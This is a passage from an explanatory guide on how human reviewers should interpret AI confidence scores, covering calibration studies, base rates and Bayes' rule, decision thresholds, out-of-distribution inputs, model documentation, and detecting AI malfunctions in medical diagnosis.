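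A better response would have been to subtract about ten points from each score. The notice didn't include this advice, and its example of overconfidence was an AI that gives a confidence of 90% but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A notice that included the ten-point correction might have worked better, but the study didn't test one. It also didn't test the notice and the feedback separately, so it is unclear which of them lowered trust.

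Some researchers doubt that calibrated scores are always best for people. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), discussed by Fregosi and colleagues, found that an AI that appears more confident than it should can sometimes improve people's accuracy. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight, because exaggerated confidence leads them to give it more. In the Singapore experiments, however, exaggeration made results worse. Deliberate exaggeration would also mislead any reviewer who had learned what the scores mean and took them literally.

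### Fifty trials with the answers shown

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked whether people can learn to correct for a mismatch between an AI's confidence and its accuracy, and got a much more encouraging result. As evidence that such a mismatch hurts performance, they cite *Understanding the effects of miscalibrated AI confidence on user trust, reliance, and decision efficacy*, a 2025 paper by the Singapore group and three others.

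The researchers recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each. Participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They had to judge whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether their judgement was correct, and earned a cent each time it was. Watching the dots didn't help because the researchers had made all the colours equally numerous, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue.

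The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, and only the scores differed.

| Condition | Typical score when the AI was right | Typical score when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

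People with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials they accepted only 19%, while recognising 92% of its right ones. They had learned that a 50% score from this AI suggested a wrong answer. Even people in the standard condition had some learning to do, because the scores they saw weren't strictly calibrated either, and an answer marked 70% was almost always right.

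Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that uses log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.39. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 20% has −1.39. In the model, a person turns the AI's score into an estimate of the chance that the AI is right:

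log-odds of the person's estimate = b + w × log-odds of the AI's score

Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers all the estimates together. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly the estimate responds to the score. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. On average, participants started with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69. For a score of 80%, this gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, which converts back to 83%. A score of 20% becomes 41%, so participants at first treated low scores as if they were much higher.

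After each trial the person compares the outcome, 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with their estimate. Suppose the AI shows 80%, the person estimates 0.83, and the AI is wrong. The error is 0 − 0.83 = −0.83. The person changes b by a fraction of this error, and w by a fraction of the error multiplied by the log-odds of the score. These fractions are called learning rates, and the procedure is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain Pavlovian conditioning. In the overconfident condition, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b falls from 0.60 to 0.22 and w from 0.69 to 0.63. The next time the AI shows 80%, the person's estimate is 75%, down from 83%.

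After fifty such steps, b had fallen to −1.9 on average in the overconfident condition, so participants who had first taken a score of 50% as a 65% chance now took it as about 13%. In the underconfident condition, b had risen to 2.5, and participants took the same score as about 92%. The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' individual decisions, compared with 50% for guessing.

The reversed scale was much harder to learn. To do well, participants had to make w negative, so that a high score counted against the AI. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they didn't exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials. In the reversed condition 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. By the end, w averaged −2.15 among learners in the reversed condition and 0.01 among non-learners, so the non-learners as a group had stopped following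 the misleading scores but had not learned how to use them.

In the model, learners changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as non-learners after the AI was wrong. This doesn't really explain why the groups differed, because Li and Steyvers estimated the learning rates from the same answers they used to divide people into the two groups. It remains unclear why some people gave up their first assumption and others didn't. Reviewers can encounter reversed scales, for example, when one product reports confidence and its replacement reports uncertainty, or when a face-comparison program shows the distance between two faces instead of their similarity.

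### Why the two studies disagree

Participants in the two studies had different tasks. In Irvine, they predicted whether the AI was right from its score alone. In Singapore, they tried to recognise a city, with the score as one clue among several, and the researchers measured detection by asking them to name the type of miscalibration. People may learn to discount a score without being able to describe what is wrong with it, so the Singapore question could miss some of what they know. But the Singapore participants' decisions also showed no sign that they had corrected for the miscalibration.

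Feedback is probably the most important difference, because the learning rule has no error to correct when participants don't learn the outcomes. The Irvine participants learned the outcome within moments of each of their 50 judgements. The Singapore participants never learned it in the first experiment, and in the second they learned it only for the ten practice photographs.

The Irvine researchers also made the pattern easy to find. Their scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that an ideal observer could have correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong 97% of the time. The overconfident AI's average confidence was nearly 20 points above its accuracy, about twice the gap in the Singapore study. The Singapore researchers didn't report whether answers with higher scores were more likely to be right. If they weren't, a participant could have learned to lower every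 score by ten points but not which answers to reject.

The Singapore experiments are the better guide to reviewers at work, mainly because reviewers often learn the correct answer late or never. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent. But neither study matches reviewers' work closely, because the participants were members of the public doing short tasks with little at stake. A professional may see thousands of cases over several years and, unlike the Irvine participants, can often investigate a doubtful one.

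Long experience with a system can also give a reviewer a skewed view of its scores. If a radiologist recalls a woman because of a high score, further tests usually show within weeks whether she has cancer. If the score is low and she returns to routine screening, a missed cancer may not be found until her next examination or until she has symptoms, and by then she may be at another hospital. The radiologist therefore gets much better feedback about high scores than about low ones, and could use the system for years without learning that its low scores understate the risk.

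An organisation can do some of this learning for the reviewer by matching past scores with outcomes and reporting how many outputs in each score band were right. This requires a fair number of cases. Even with 100 known outcomes for answers marked 80%, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, and splitting the cases into subgroups makes each figure less certain. A small clinic may have to use figures from elsewhere, which can be wrong for its own patients just as the letter-sorting program's 80% was wrong for handwriting.

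## Base rates, the cost of errors and thresholds

The positive predictive value, which is the share of a program's alerts that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the condition is present. Figures from another clinic can therefore mislead a reviewer if the disease is more common in one clinic than the other, even if both run the same program on the same kind of scanner.

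Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. It flags 90% of the scans that show a bleed (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the scans that don't. These figures are close to the 89.9% and 4.9% that *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) reports from pooled studies of commercial programs for this task. A walk-in clinic and a trauma centre each run the program on 10,000 scans.

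| | Walk-in clinic (base rate 1%) | Trauma centre (base rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Scans with a bleed** | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Correct alerts** | 90 | 900 |
| **False alarms** | 495 | 450 |
| **All alerts** | 585 | 1,350 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 15% | 67% |
| **Bleeds among unflagged scans** | 10 of 9,415 (0.1%) | 100 of 8,650 (1.2%) |

The program makes mistakes at the same rates in both places. But at the walk-in clinic, scans without a bleed outnumber scans with one by 99 to 1, so false alarms on 5% of the first group outnumber correct alerts on 90% of the second. A radiologist who moves there from the trauma centre should trust an alert much less, and the absence of an alert somewhat more.

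When a condition is rare, the false-alarm rate affects the positive predictive value far more than sensitivity does. If the program found every bleed, the clinic's positive predictive value would rise only from 15% to 17%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 27%. In the studies of commercial programs that Alhasan and colleagues collected, the false-alarm rate ranged from zero to 18%. At 18%, only about one in 20 alerts at the clinic would be correct. For unselected emergency patients, they put the positive predictive value at roughly 50% to 61%, which corresponds to a bleed in about 5% to 8% of scans at their pooled error rates.

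### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without a table. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the alert appears when there is a bleed than when there is none, here 90% ÷ 5% = 18. At the walk-in clinic, the odds before the alert are 1/99. Multiplying by 18 gives 0.18, which converts to a probability of 0.18 ÷ 1.18, or 15%. At the trauma centre, the odds go from 1/9 to 2, or 67%. (The rule also reproduces the figure of just under 5% for the face search, from odds of about 1 to 2 million that any one person on file is the culprit and a match that multiplies them by 100,000.)

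A reviewer can add evidence by multiplying the odds again. If the radiologist at the clinic also sees something suspicious, and radiologists do so ten times as often in patients with a bleed as in those without, the odds rise from 0.18 to 1.8 and the probability to about 65%. This is valid only if the two findings are independent, meaning that the program's alert makes the radiologist's suspicion no more likely, either among patients with a bleed or among those without. If the program and the radiologist both reacted to the same bright patch, the multiplication counts it twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that people who treat overlapping evidence as independent can make worse decisions with an AI's help than alone.

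### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A calibrated percentage already includes a base rate, that of the cases on which someone calibrated it. If the program moves to a place with a different base rate, the reviewer can replace the old one:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the condition here ÷ odds of the condition where the score was calibrated)

Suppose the program's developer calibrated it at the trauma centre, and it gives a scan at the clinic a 50% chance of showing a bleed, which is odds of 1. The overall odds of a bleed are 1/99 at the clinic and 1/9 at the trauma centre, so the correction divides the scan's odds by 11. The new odds are 1/11, a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8%. By the same calculation, a score of 90% becomes 45%, and 99% becomes 90%.

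The correction assumes that only the proportion of patients with bleeds differs between the two places. Patients with bleeds must receive the same spread of scores in both, and so must patients without them. This assumption can easily fail. Commercial programs detect 95% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only about 85% of those between the skull and the brain's outer covering, according to Alhasan and colleagues, so the programs will miss more bleeds at a hospital with more of the second type. A trauma centre may also have many patients with old injuries or past surgery that resemble a fresh bleed. A new scanner, a different age group and other changes covered by a system's known limitations can also break the assumption.

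A reviewer can also overcorrect for the base rate. The figure of one cancer in six for an elevated Transpara score is a positive predictive value, so it already accounts for how rare breast cancer is, and a radiologist who lowers it for that reason counts the base rate twice. Similarly, if a program takes the reason for the scan as an input, its score may already reflect part of the difference in base rates between a clinic and a trauma centre.

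### When to act

An alert that is right 15% of the time may not sound worth acting on, but this depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let p be the probability of a bleed. Acting on the alert costs F if there is no bleed (a false alarm), and ignoring it costs M if there is one (a miss). Both costs count only the harm beyond that of the right decision. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × F and ignoring costs p × M, so acting is better when

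(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should act when the chance of a bleed is above 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. Suppose 100 patients each have a 5% chance of a bleed. Acting on all of them causes 95 false alarms, while ignoring them all causes 5 misses, which is equally bad because 5 × 19 = 95. The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put a monetary value on a life.

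With these costs, the doctor at the walk-in clinic should act on the program's alerts even though 85% of them are wrong, and on the score that fell from 50% to 8%. A reviewer who starts ignoring alerts because most are false may be making a serious mistake.

Often the reviewer can also check further, which creates a second threshold. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and costs 0.3 times as much as a false alarm. Checking is best when the probability is between about 1.6% and 70%, because 0.3 is then less than both 19p and 1 − p. Below that range the doctor can send the patient home, and above it the doctor should start treatment without waiting.

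### Whose costs are in the default setting?

Most programs arrive with a threshold that the provider has chosen. Setting a threshold on a calibrated probability implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, even if nobody made that judgment deliberately. A threshold of 50% treats the two as equally bad, and one of 80% treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a cancer tool that passes a case to a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This setting makes sense if an error does 20 times as much harm as taking up the doctor's time. A hospital that is very short of doctors might reasonably choose a higher threshold.

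A default setting can also reflect another site's base rate. If the provider calibrated the brain-scan program at the trauma centre and set it to raise an alert at 5%, then at the walk-in clinic it will raise alerts for patients whose real chance of a bleed is as low as about 0.5%. To get alerts at a real 5%, the clinic would have to raise the setting to about 37%.

The usual measures of performance don't determine where the threshold should be. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI replaced the first of the two people who read each mammogram. At the threshold the researchers had fixed in advance, it found as large a share of the cancers as human first readers but raised more false alarms, and the final decisions were 80.8% accurate, compared with 85.0% when a person read first. Accuracy counts a needless recall and a missed cancer as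 equally bad, though few patients would. It also depends on the base rate, which the researchers had raised by including extra cancers.

A higher positive predictive value isn't always an improvement. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* considers programs that take women with low-scoring mammograms off the radiologist's list. Raising the cut-off removes more women, so a larger share of those who remain have cancer and the positive predictive value goes up. But the program may also have removed more women who have cancer.

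### What doctors and lay people do with base rates

Few people, including doctors, get this arithmetic right without help. Valetopoulou, Williams and Marcus (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence improve medicine's uncomfortable relationship with Maths?*, describe a question researchers asked health professionals in 1978. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? If the test catches every case, the answer is about 2%, because 1,000 people produce 1 true positive and about 50 false ones. Most of the health professionals gave a figure that was too high. Other researchers repeated the study 36 years later and got similar results.

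The best-known problem of this kind concerns mammograms. The base rate of cancer is 1%, the sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is just under 10%, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of cancer. David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 of 100 doctors estimated this chance at between 70% and 80%. Gerd Gigerenzer, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, calls this study informal, but describes systematic experiments in which doctors' estimates ranged from 1% to 90%. A patient's decision about a biopsy could depend on which doctor explained the result.

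Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that much of the difficulty comes from percentages. They rewrote the mammogram problem with counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies:

- 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer.
- 8 of these 10 get a positive mammogram.
- 95 of the 990 women without cancer also get one.

The answer is 8 out of 8 + 95. The base rate needs no separate step because it is already in the counts.

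They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 such problems, once with percentages and once with counts, on different days. An answer counted as correct only if the number was exact and the student's notes showed a valid method. By this standard, 16% of answers were correct with percentages and 46% with counts. A common mistake with percentages was to give the sensitivity as the answer. Students did this 67 times, almost as often as they answered correctly (69 times).

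Professionals also do better with counts than with percentages. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), 48 doctors in Munich and Düsseldorf worked out the positive predictive values of four tests. They were right in 10% of cases when given percentages and 46% when given counts. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports a rise from 20% to 39%.

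Later research found that counts help, but that most people still get the answer wrong. In a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, an average of 4% of people answered correctly with percentages and 24% with counts. In the three studies of *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, 14% to 17% were right even with counts. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) set out to explain the meta-analysis result and found that many people converted the counts back into percentages before they started, which left them with the harder calculation. They suspect that school mathematics taught people to do this.

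Psychologists also disagree about why counts help. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes two explanations. One is that the mind evolved to handle counts, and the other is that counts merely make it obvious that the true positives are part of a larger group of positives. The paper adds that diagrams and skill with numbers also improve performance. On either explanation, a hospital can do the calculation once, so that staff don't have to, and show the result beside each alert, for example "At this clinic, about 15 of every 100 alerts are right."

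These experiments tested whether people could calculate on paper. Someone who has followed up several hundred alerts may know roughly how many were false without having heard of Bayes' rule. But such experience goes out of date when the base rate changes.

### Wrong base rates and stated error rates

A program can also pass on a wrong base rate from its training data. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people in Britain diagnosed imaginary patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from symptoms that don't clearly separate the three. They had read that colds are extremely common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Each person used two programs, one trained on equal numbers of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue. Advice from the skewed program doubled the odds that people chose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced one.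 Over time they chose dengue more often even before they saw the skewed program's advice.

People who worked with the skewed program also ignored much of its good advice. When they had started with a wrong answer and the program was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced program. They seem to have noticed that something was off without being able to tell which answers it affected. (Equal numbers are a poor base rate for Europe too, so even the balanced program would need correcting before anyone used it there.)

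Telling people how often an AI is wrong can help a little. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. An AI helped with the first 60 samples, and the students then judged another 25 alone. One group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The two messages were equivalent, but the one about errors did more to stop students from following wrong advice and from repeating the AI's mistakes when they worked alone.

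In a later experiment, students who read a general warning before using the AI still made more errors than students who had no AI. People could do this task well unaided, so the AI could do little to improve their results. Whether the AI's errors were false alarms or misses also made no significant difference. In real medicine, the two would usually have very different consequences.

An overall error rate is less informative to a reviewer than a positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right. Suppose half of 100 samples are diseased and two AIs each get 20 wrong. The first AI's errors are all false alarms, so 50 of its 70 positive results and all 30 of its negative results are right. The second AI's errors are all misses, so all 30 of its positive results are right, but 20 of its 70 negative results are wrong. Both have a 20% error rate, but a reviewer should double-check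 the first AI's positive results and the second AI's negative results.

### Rejecting an accusation

The consequences of errors may help to explain a surprising experiment from December 2025. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues had 373 people judge whether short statements about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. Each person read ten statements, half of which contained lies. A fictitious AI's verdict appeared on a slider from a confident "lie" to a confident "true", and people gave their own verdict on a similar slider. Some participants were told that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and its verdicts were right about that often.

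On a 100-point scale, people moved the AI's "lie" verdicts an average of 19 points towards "true", but its "true" verdicts only 5 points towards "lie". They also moved confident "lie" verdicts further than less confident ones. The scale explains part of this, because a slider at one end can move in only one direction, and even random answers would land far from it. But that also applies to "true" verdicts, and people did not adjust those more as the AI's confidence rose.

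Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. People may overrate their own ability to spot lies, and those who thought they had outperformed the AI tended to change its verdicts more (r = 0.34). People may also assume honesty by default and hesitate to accuse someone falsely.

The threshold formula gives this hesitation some support. Here a false alarm means accusing an honest person. If an accusation is right 89% of the time, it is better to make it unless a false accusation is more than about eight times as bad as an undetected lie. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. That ten-to-one ratio sets the threshold at 91%, which this AI doesn't reach.

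Base rates also give a reason to doubt an accusation. The instructions didn't mention that half the statements contained lies. A participant who assumed that one in ten did should have thought an accusation from the 89% accurate AI was only 47% likely to be right. In an insurance office where 1% of claims are fraudulent, the same accusation would be right about 8% of the time, so a clerk who rejected it would usually be correct.

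However, the harm of a false accusation can't justify everything the participants did. It is a reason to demand more certainty before accusing someone, but it doesn't make the person less likely to have lied, and participants used the slider to judge truthfulness. If the harm of a false accusation relative to a missed lie is fixed, the threshold for accusing someone is fixed too, and a more confident accusation should pass it more easily. The experiment also didn't test this explanation, since participants read nothing about what would happen to a person they accused.

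Distrust of the AI's confidence is a better excuse. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. Participants couldn't know this, but those with the 54% AI had good reason to doubt any verdict it presented as nearly certain. When the researchers combined accusations and "true" verdicts, people made larger adjustments to very confident verdicts only when they had the 54% AI.

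The strongest evidence of a real mistake is that people advised by the 89% AI separated lies from truths less well than the AI did, with an AUC of 0.76 against its 0.90. Someone who is merely reluctant to accuse shifts every verdict towards "true" but keeps the verdicts in the same order, so the AUC doesn't fall. Combining people who were reluctant to different degrees could explain some of the drop. Most of it probably came from people replacing good verdicts with their own guesses, since earlier research found that people without help detect lies about as well as chance.

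An insurer could let its clerks be cautious without losing the AI's information by asking them to record how likely they think fraud is before they decide what to do. It could also ask them to treat a high figure as a reason to ask the customer for receipts.

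## Known limitations and cases outside a system's range

Correcting a score for a new base rate doesn't help if the program recognises bleeds less well in one hospital than in another. The reviewer also needs to know which cases the program can handle and whether the one on the screen is among them.

### A blurred photograph and an unfamiliar patient

Suppose a program uses photographs to judge whether two patients, Anna and Ben, have cancerous moles. Anna's photograph is blurred. Ben's is sharp, but he has dark skin, and the developer trained the program almost entirely on photographs of pale skin.

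The program's answer for Anna is uncertain because her image doesn't contain enough information for any program to give a firm answer. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Its answer for Ben is uncertain because it was trained on too few photographs of dark skin. This is epistemic uncertainty. Training the program on many more such photographs would help Ben but not Anna.

A nurse can take a sharper picture of Anna's mole. Some harmless moles look just like cancers, so if the answer is still unclear, a biopsy will add information that no photograph contains. Retaking Ben's picture won't help, and it could mislead the doctor, since the program may give the same wrong answer five times and so look reliable. Ben's doctor should ask a dermatologist who has treated many patients with dark skin.

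The doctor can't count on a low score as a warning about Ben, because a classifier can assign very high confidence to an input unlike anything in its training data.

### A horse that is "100% dog"

Suppose a vet's program sorts animals into cats and dogs by weight alone. Its developer trained it on cats and dogs weighing between 2 and 70 kg, and it arrived at this formula:

log-odds that the animal is a dog = 0.5 × (weight in kg − 10)

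An animal of 10 kg has log-odds of 0, or a 50% chance of being a dog. At 4 kg the chance is 5%, so the program reports a cat with 95% confidence. At 20 kg it reports a dog with 99% confidence, and all three results are sensible.

If someone puts a 500 kg horse on the scales, the log-odds are 0.5 × (500 − 10) = 245, and the screen shows "dog, 100%". The formula measures how far an animal's weight is from the 10 kg boundary, and the horse is further from it than any dog. It doesn't measure how different the animal is from those in the training data, and the system can't answer "neither".

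A 10 kg turkey would get a score of 50%, the same as a large cat or a small dog of that weight. So the vet can't tell from a score near 50% whether the animal is a borderline case or something the program was never meant to sort.

Training several versions of the program and looking for disagreement might not help. One version might put the boundary at 9 kg and another at 11 kg, but they would all call the horse a dog. A separate warning for any animal over 70 kg would catch the horse but miss the turkey, whose weight is ordinary, so a case that triggers no warning may still be unfamiliar.

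Real classifiers use many more features and have more complicated boundaries than toy examples, and not every strange input gets a high score. But a radiology model confidently labelled an apple-shaped object a prosthesis, so the problem can occur in real classifiers too.

### The intended range and the tested range

Engineers specify the conditions in which a self-driving car is supposed to work, called its operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. The sign is outside the domain, so the car's sign detector should not classify it.

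The same paper separates such inputs from those that are inside the domain but that the developer's data covers poorly, which could include a European sign half covered in snow. The distinction matters when a reviewer reads a product's documents, because a product described as "intended for adults" may have been tested on hardly anyone over 85.

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build and test a system and the cases it now receives. A changed base rate is one form. New hospital equipment can also cause a shift. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out that nobody can be sure how a trained network will behave on data from a new device without testing it, and that the developers may have to retrain the network.

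A reviewer can often recognise a single unsuitable case by looking at it, but a gradual shift in the cases is much harder to see because each one may look normal on its own.

### Where developers state the limits

Developers state limitations in several places. Instructions for use are the manual that comes with a product, and the EU's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems. A model card is a short document about a trained model, with test results under various conditions and notes on where the model should and shouldn't be used. A system card, which AI companies often publish with a new language model, can also cover the safeguards around the model. The shortest form is an on-screen notice, such as the line "AI can make mistakes" under a chatbot's answer.

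Many model cards, the documents published with AI models, leave out the models' limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found a limitations section in only 17.4%. Cards for the best-known models may be more complete. *Learning From the Best* (2026) used a keyword search and found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models. The two figures don't show that cards have improved, because the later study had a tiny sample, covered only popular models and counted a wider range of text.

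If a document doesn't mention children, a reviewer can't conclude that the product works on them. The developer may have tested it on children and found no problem, or may never have tested it on a child.

### Turning a line into a check

General statements about a system's limitations become useful once the reviewer turns them into questions about the case at hand. Aidoc, a medical software company, has a model card for its program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. According to the card, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*, the program's alerts include a compressed preview image that clinicians should use only to decide which scans to read first, not for diagnosis.

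A radiologist can use this line to check two things. The first is whether they are using the alert to choose which scan to open next or already to decide whether the patient has a bleed. The second is image quality, because compression can remove the detail needed to see a small bleed. The radiologist still has to read the scans without an alert, because the tool only moves some scans up the queue.

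The table adds three checks that apply to almost any product. For each, the radiologist has to look up the relevant entry in the documents or ask the supplier.

| What the document covers | Question about this scan | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended use** | Am I only deciding what to read first? | Open the full scan before making a diagnosis |
| **Input quality** | Is this the original image, sharp and complete? | Find the original or repeat the scan |
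| **Population** | Did the tests include patients of this age and type? | Read the scan as if there were no program |
| **Version** | Does the version on the screen match the one in the document? | Treat the published error rates as out of date |
| **Untested conditions** | Is the scan free of anything the tests left out, such as past surgery or a new scanner? | Rely on your own reading and report the gap |

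A radiologist can't go through five questions for every scan. The version and the scanner stay the same for months, so one person can check them for the whole department. Software could compare the patient's age with the tested range. The radiologist would then answer only the questions that require looking at the image.

### Do reviewers read these documents?

The evidence on this is mostly indirect. Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* warned that busy staff may ignore or misunderstand information about a system unless it is easy to find and well organised. They preferred to have it inside the software and complained about developers' jargon. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, reports that doctors who want to check AI products themselves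 lack training, time and information from manufacturers.

People say they like short labels. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment, 87% of participants found labels describing a medical AI easy to read and 84% found them easy to understand. But these are the opinions of people whom the researchers had asked to look at the labels. In the Singapore experiments, a notice about miscalibrated confidence didn't improve people's decisions, although most participants could then describe the AI correctly.

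Whether the law should require such documents has become a political question in the United States. Since January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its intended population, its known limits and how the developer validated it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. In October 2026 ONC, the federal office for health information technology, dropped the requirement in a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which takes effect around the end of the year. According to Healthcare Dive, the office said its plan would remove redundant requirements and lower developers'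 costs, while groups representing healthcare providers objected that it would make clinicians' work harder and weaken trust in clinical AI.

Neither argument shows whether the documents help clinicians. A document can be costly to produce and still be useful, and low trust may be justified if the product is poor.

### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

A limitation statement describes a system as it was when tested. If the system later malfunctions, the reviewer has to notice without help from the statement. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors can do this.

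The researchers recruited 48 participants in Germany, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers had scripted the AI's advice to be right for 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the 10 after that and none of the last 10. For the last 10, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording's sound waves, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

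Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then change it. Psychologists call the second method cognitive forcing and expect it to stop people from adopting a machine's answer without thinking.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so every wrong final answer in the last block matched the AI's. Participants therefore accepted its wrong advice 42% of the time.

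Answering before seeing the advice didn't help. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, a gap of that size in one block could be due to chance, so the trial isn't good evidence that cognitive forcing does harm. But the initial answers of those who answered first stayed roughly as accurate throughout, which means they often gave up a right answer.

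After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, and in the group that answered first, it began to fall before their trust in the AI did.

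The decline was hard to recognise. A doctor who judges 80% of recordings correctly, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 2 recordings in 10. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, they would disagree on 4 or 5. The doctor would see more disagreements but couldn't tell whose mistakes they were, and the paper describes no step at which participants learned the right answer.

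The participants had also read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. A doctor who is 80% accurate and believes this figure should side with the AI when they disagree, because the odds that the AI is right are (0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.04 × 0.80), or 6 to 1. If the AI is only 60% accurate, the odds are nearly 3 to 1 in the doctor's favour. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the stated accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI, though they didn't test this by leaving the figure out for some participants.

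Reading the information sheet more carefully would have helped a little. It gave the AI's sensitivity as 97% and its specificity (the share of normal recordings it correctly calls normal) as 89%. An overall accuracy of 96% is so close to the sensitivity that most of the validation recordings must have been abnormal. On the trial's equal mix of normal and abnormal recordings, a working AI would have been right only about 93% of the time. According to the sheet, the training recordings came from people aged 0 to 21, so a doctor with a 70-year-old patient should have hesitated to use the program at all. Neither the accuracy figures nor the age range could have shown that the AI was about to fail.

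The trial made the failure unusually fast and complete, and doctors in a clinic could have examined the patient or ordered an ultrasound. But they would also have been busier, and a real decline might be too slow to notice. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers watch for malfunctions by tracking results over many patients, which they can do better than a doctor seeing one patient at a time.

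### How the AI did on similar cases

If a system's overall accuracy can mislead, its accuracy on cases like the present one might be a better guide. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) recommends giving doctors this narrower figure. The article draws on a study of 272 people that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. According to the article, showing how the AI had done on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy didn't.

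Participants in the underlying study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), were members of the public, not doctors. They judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year from basic facts such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right for 32 of the 40. Everyone had ten practice cases and learned the right answer after each decision.

The researchers produced the figures for similar cases by training a second, simpler program on the AI's mistakes. This program grouped people by their characteristics, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for the relevant group, for example "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

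| What participants saw | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

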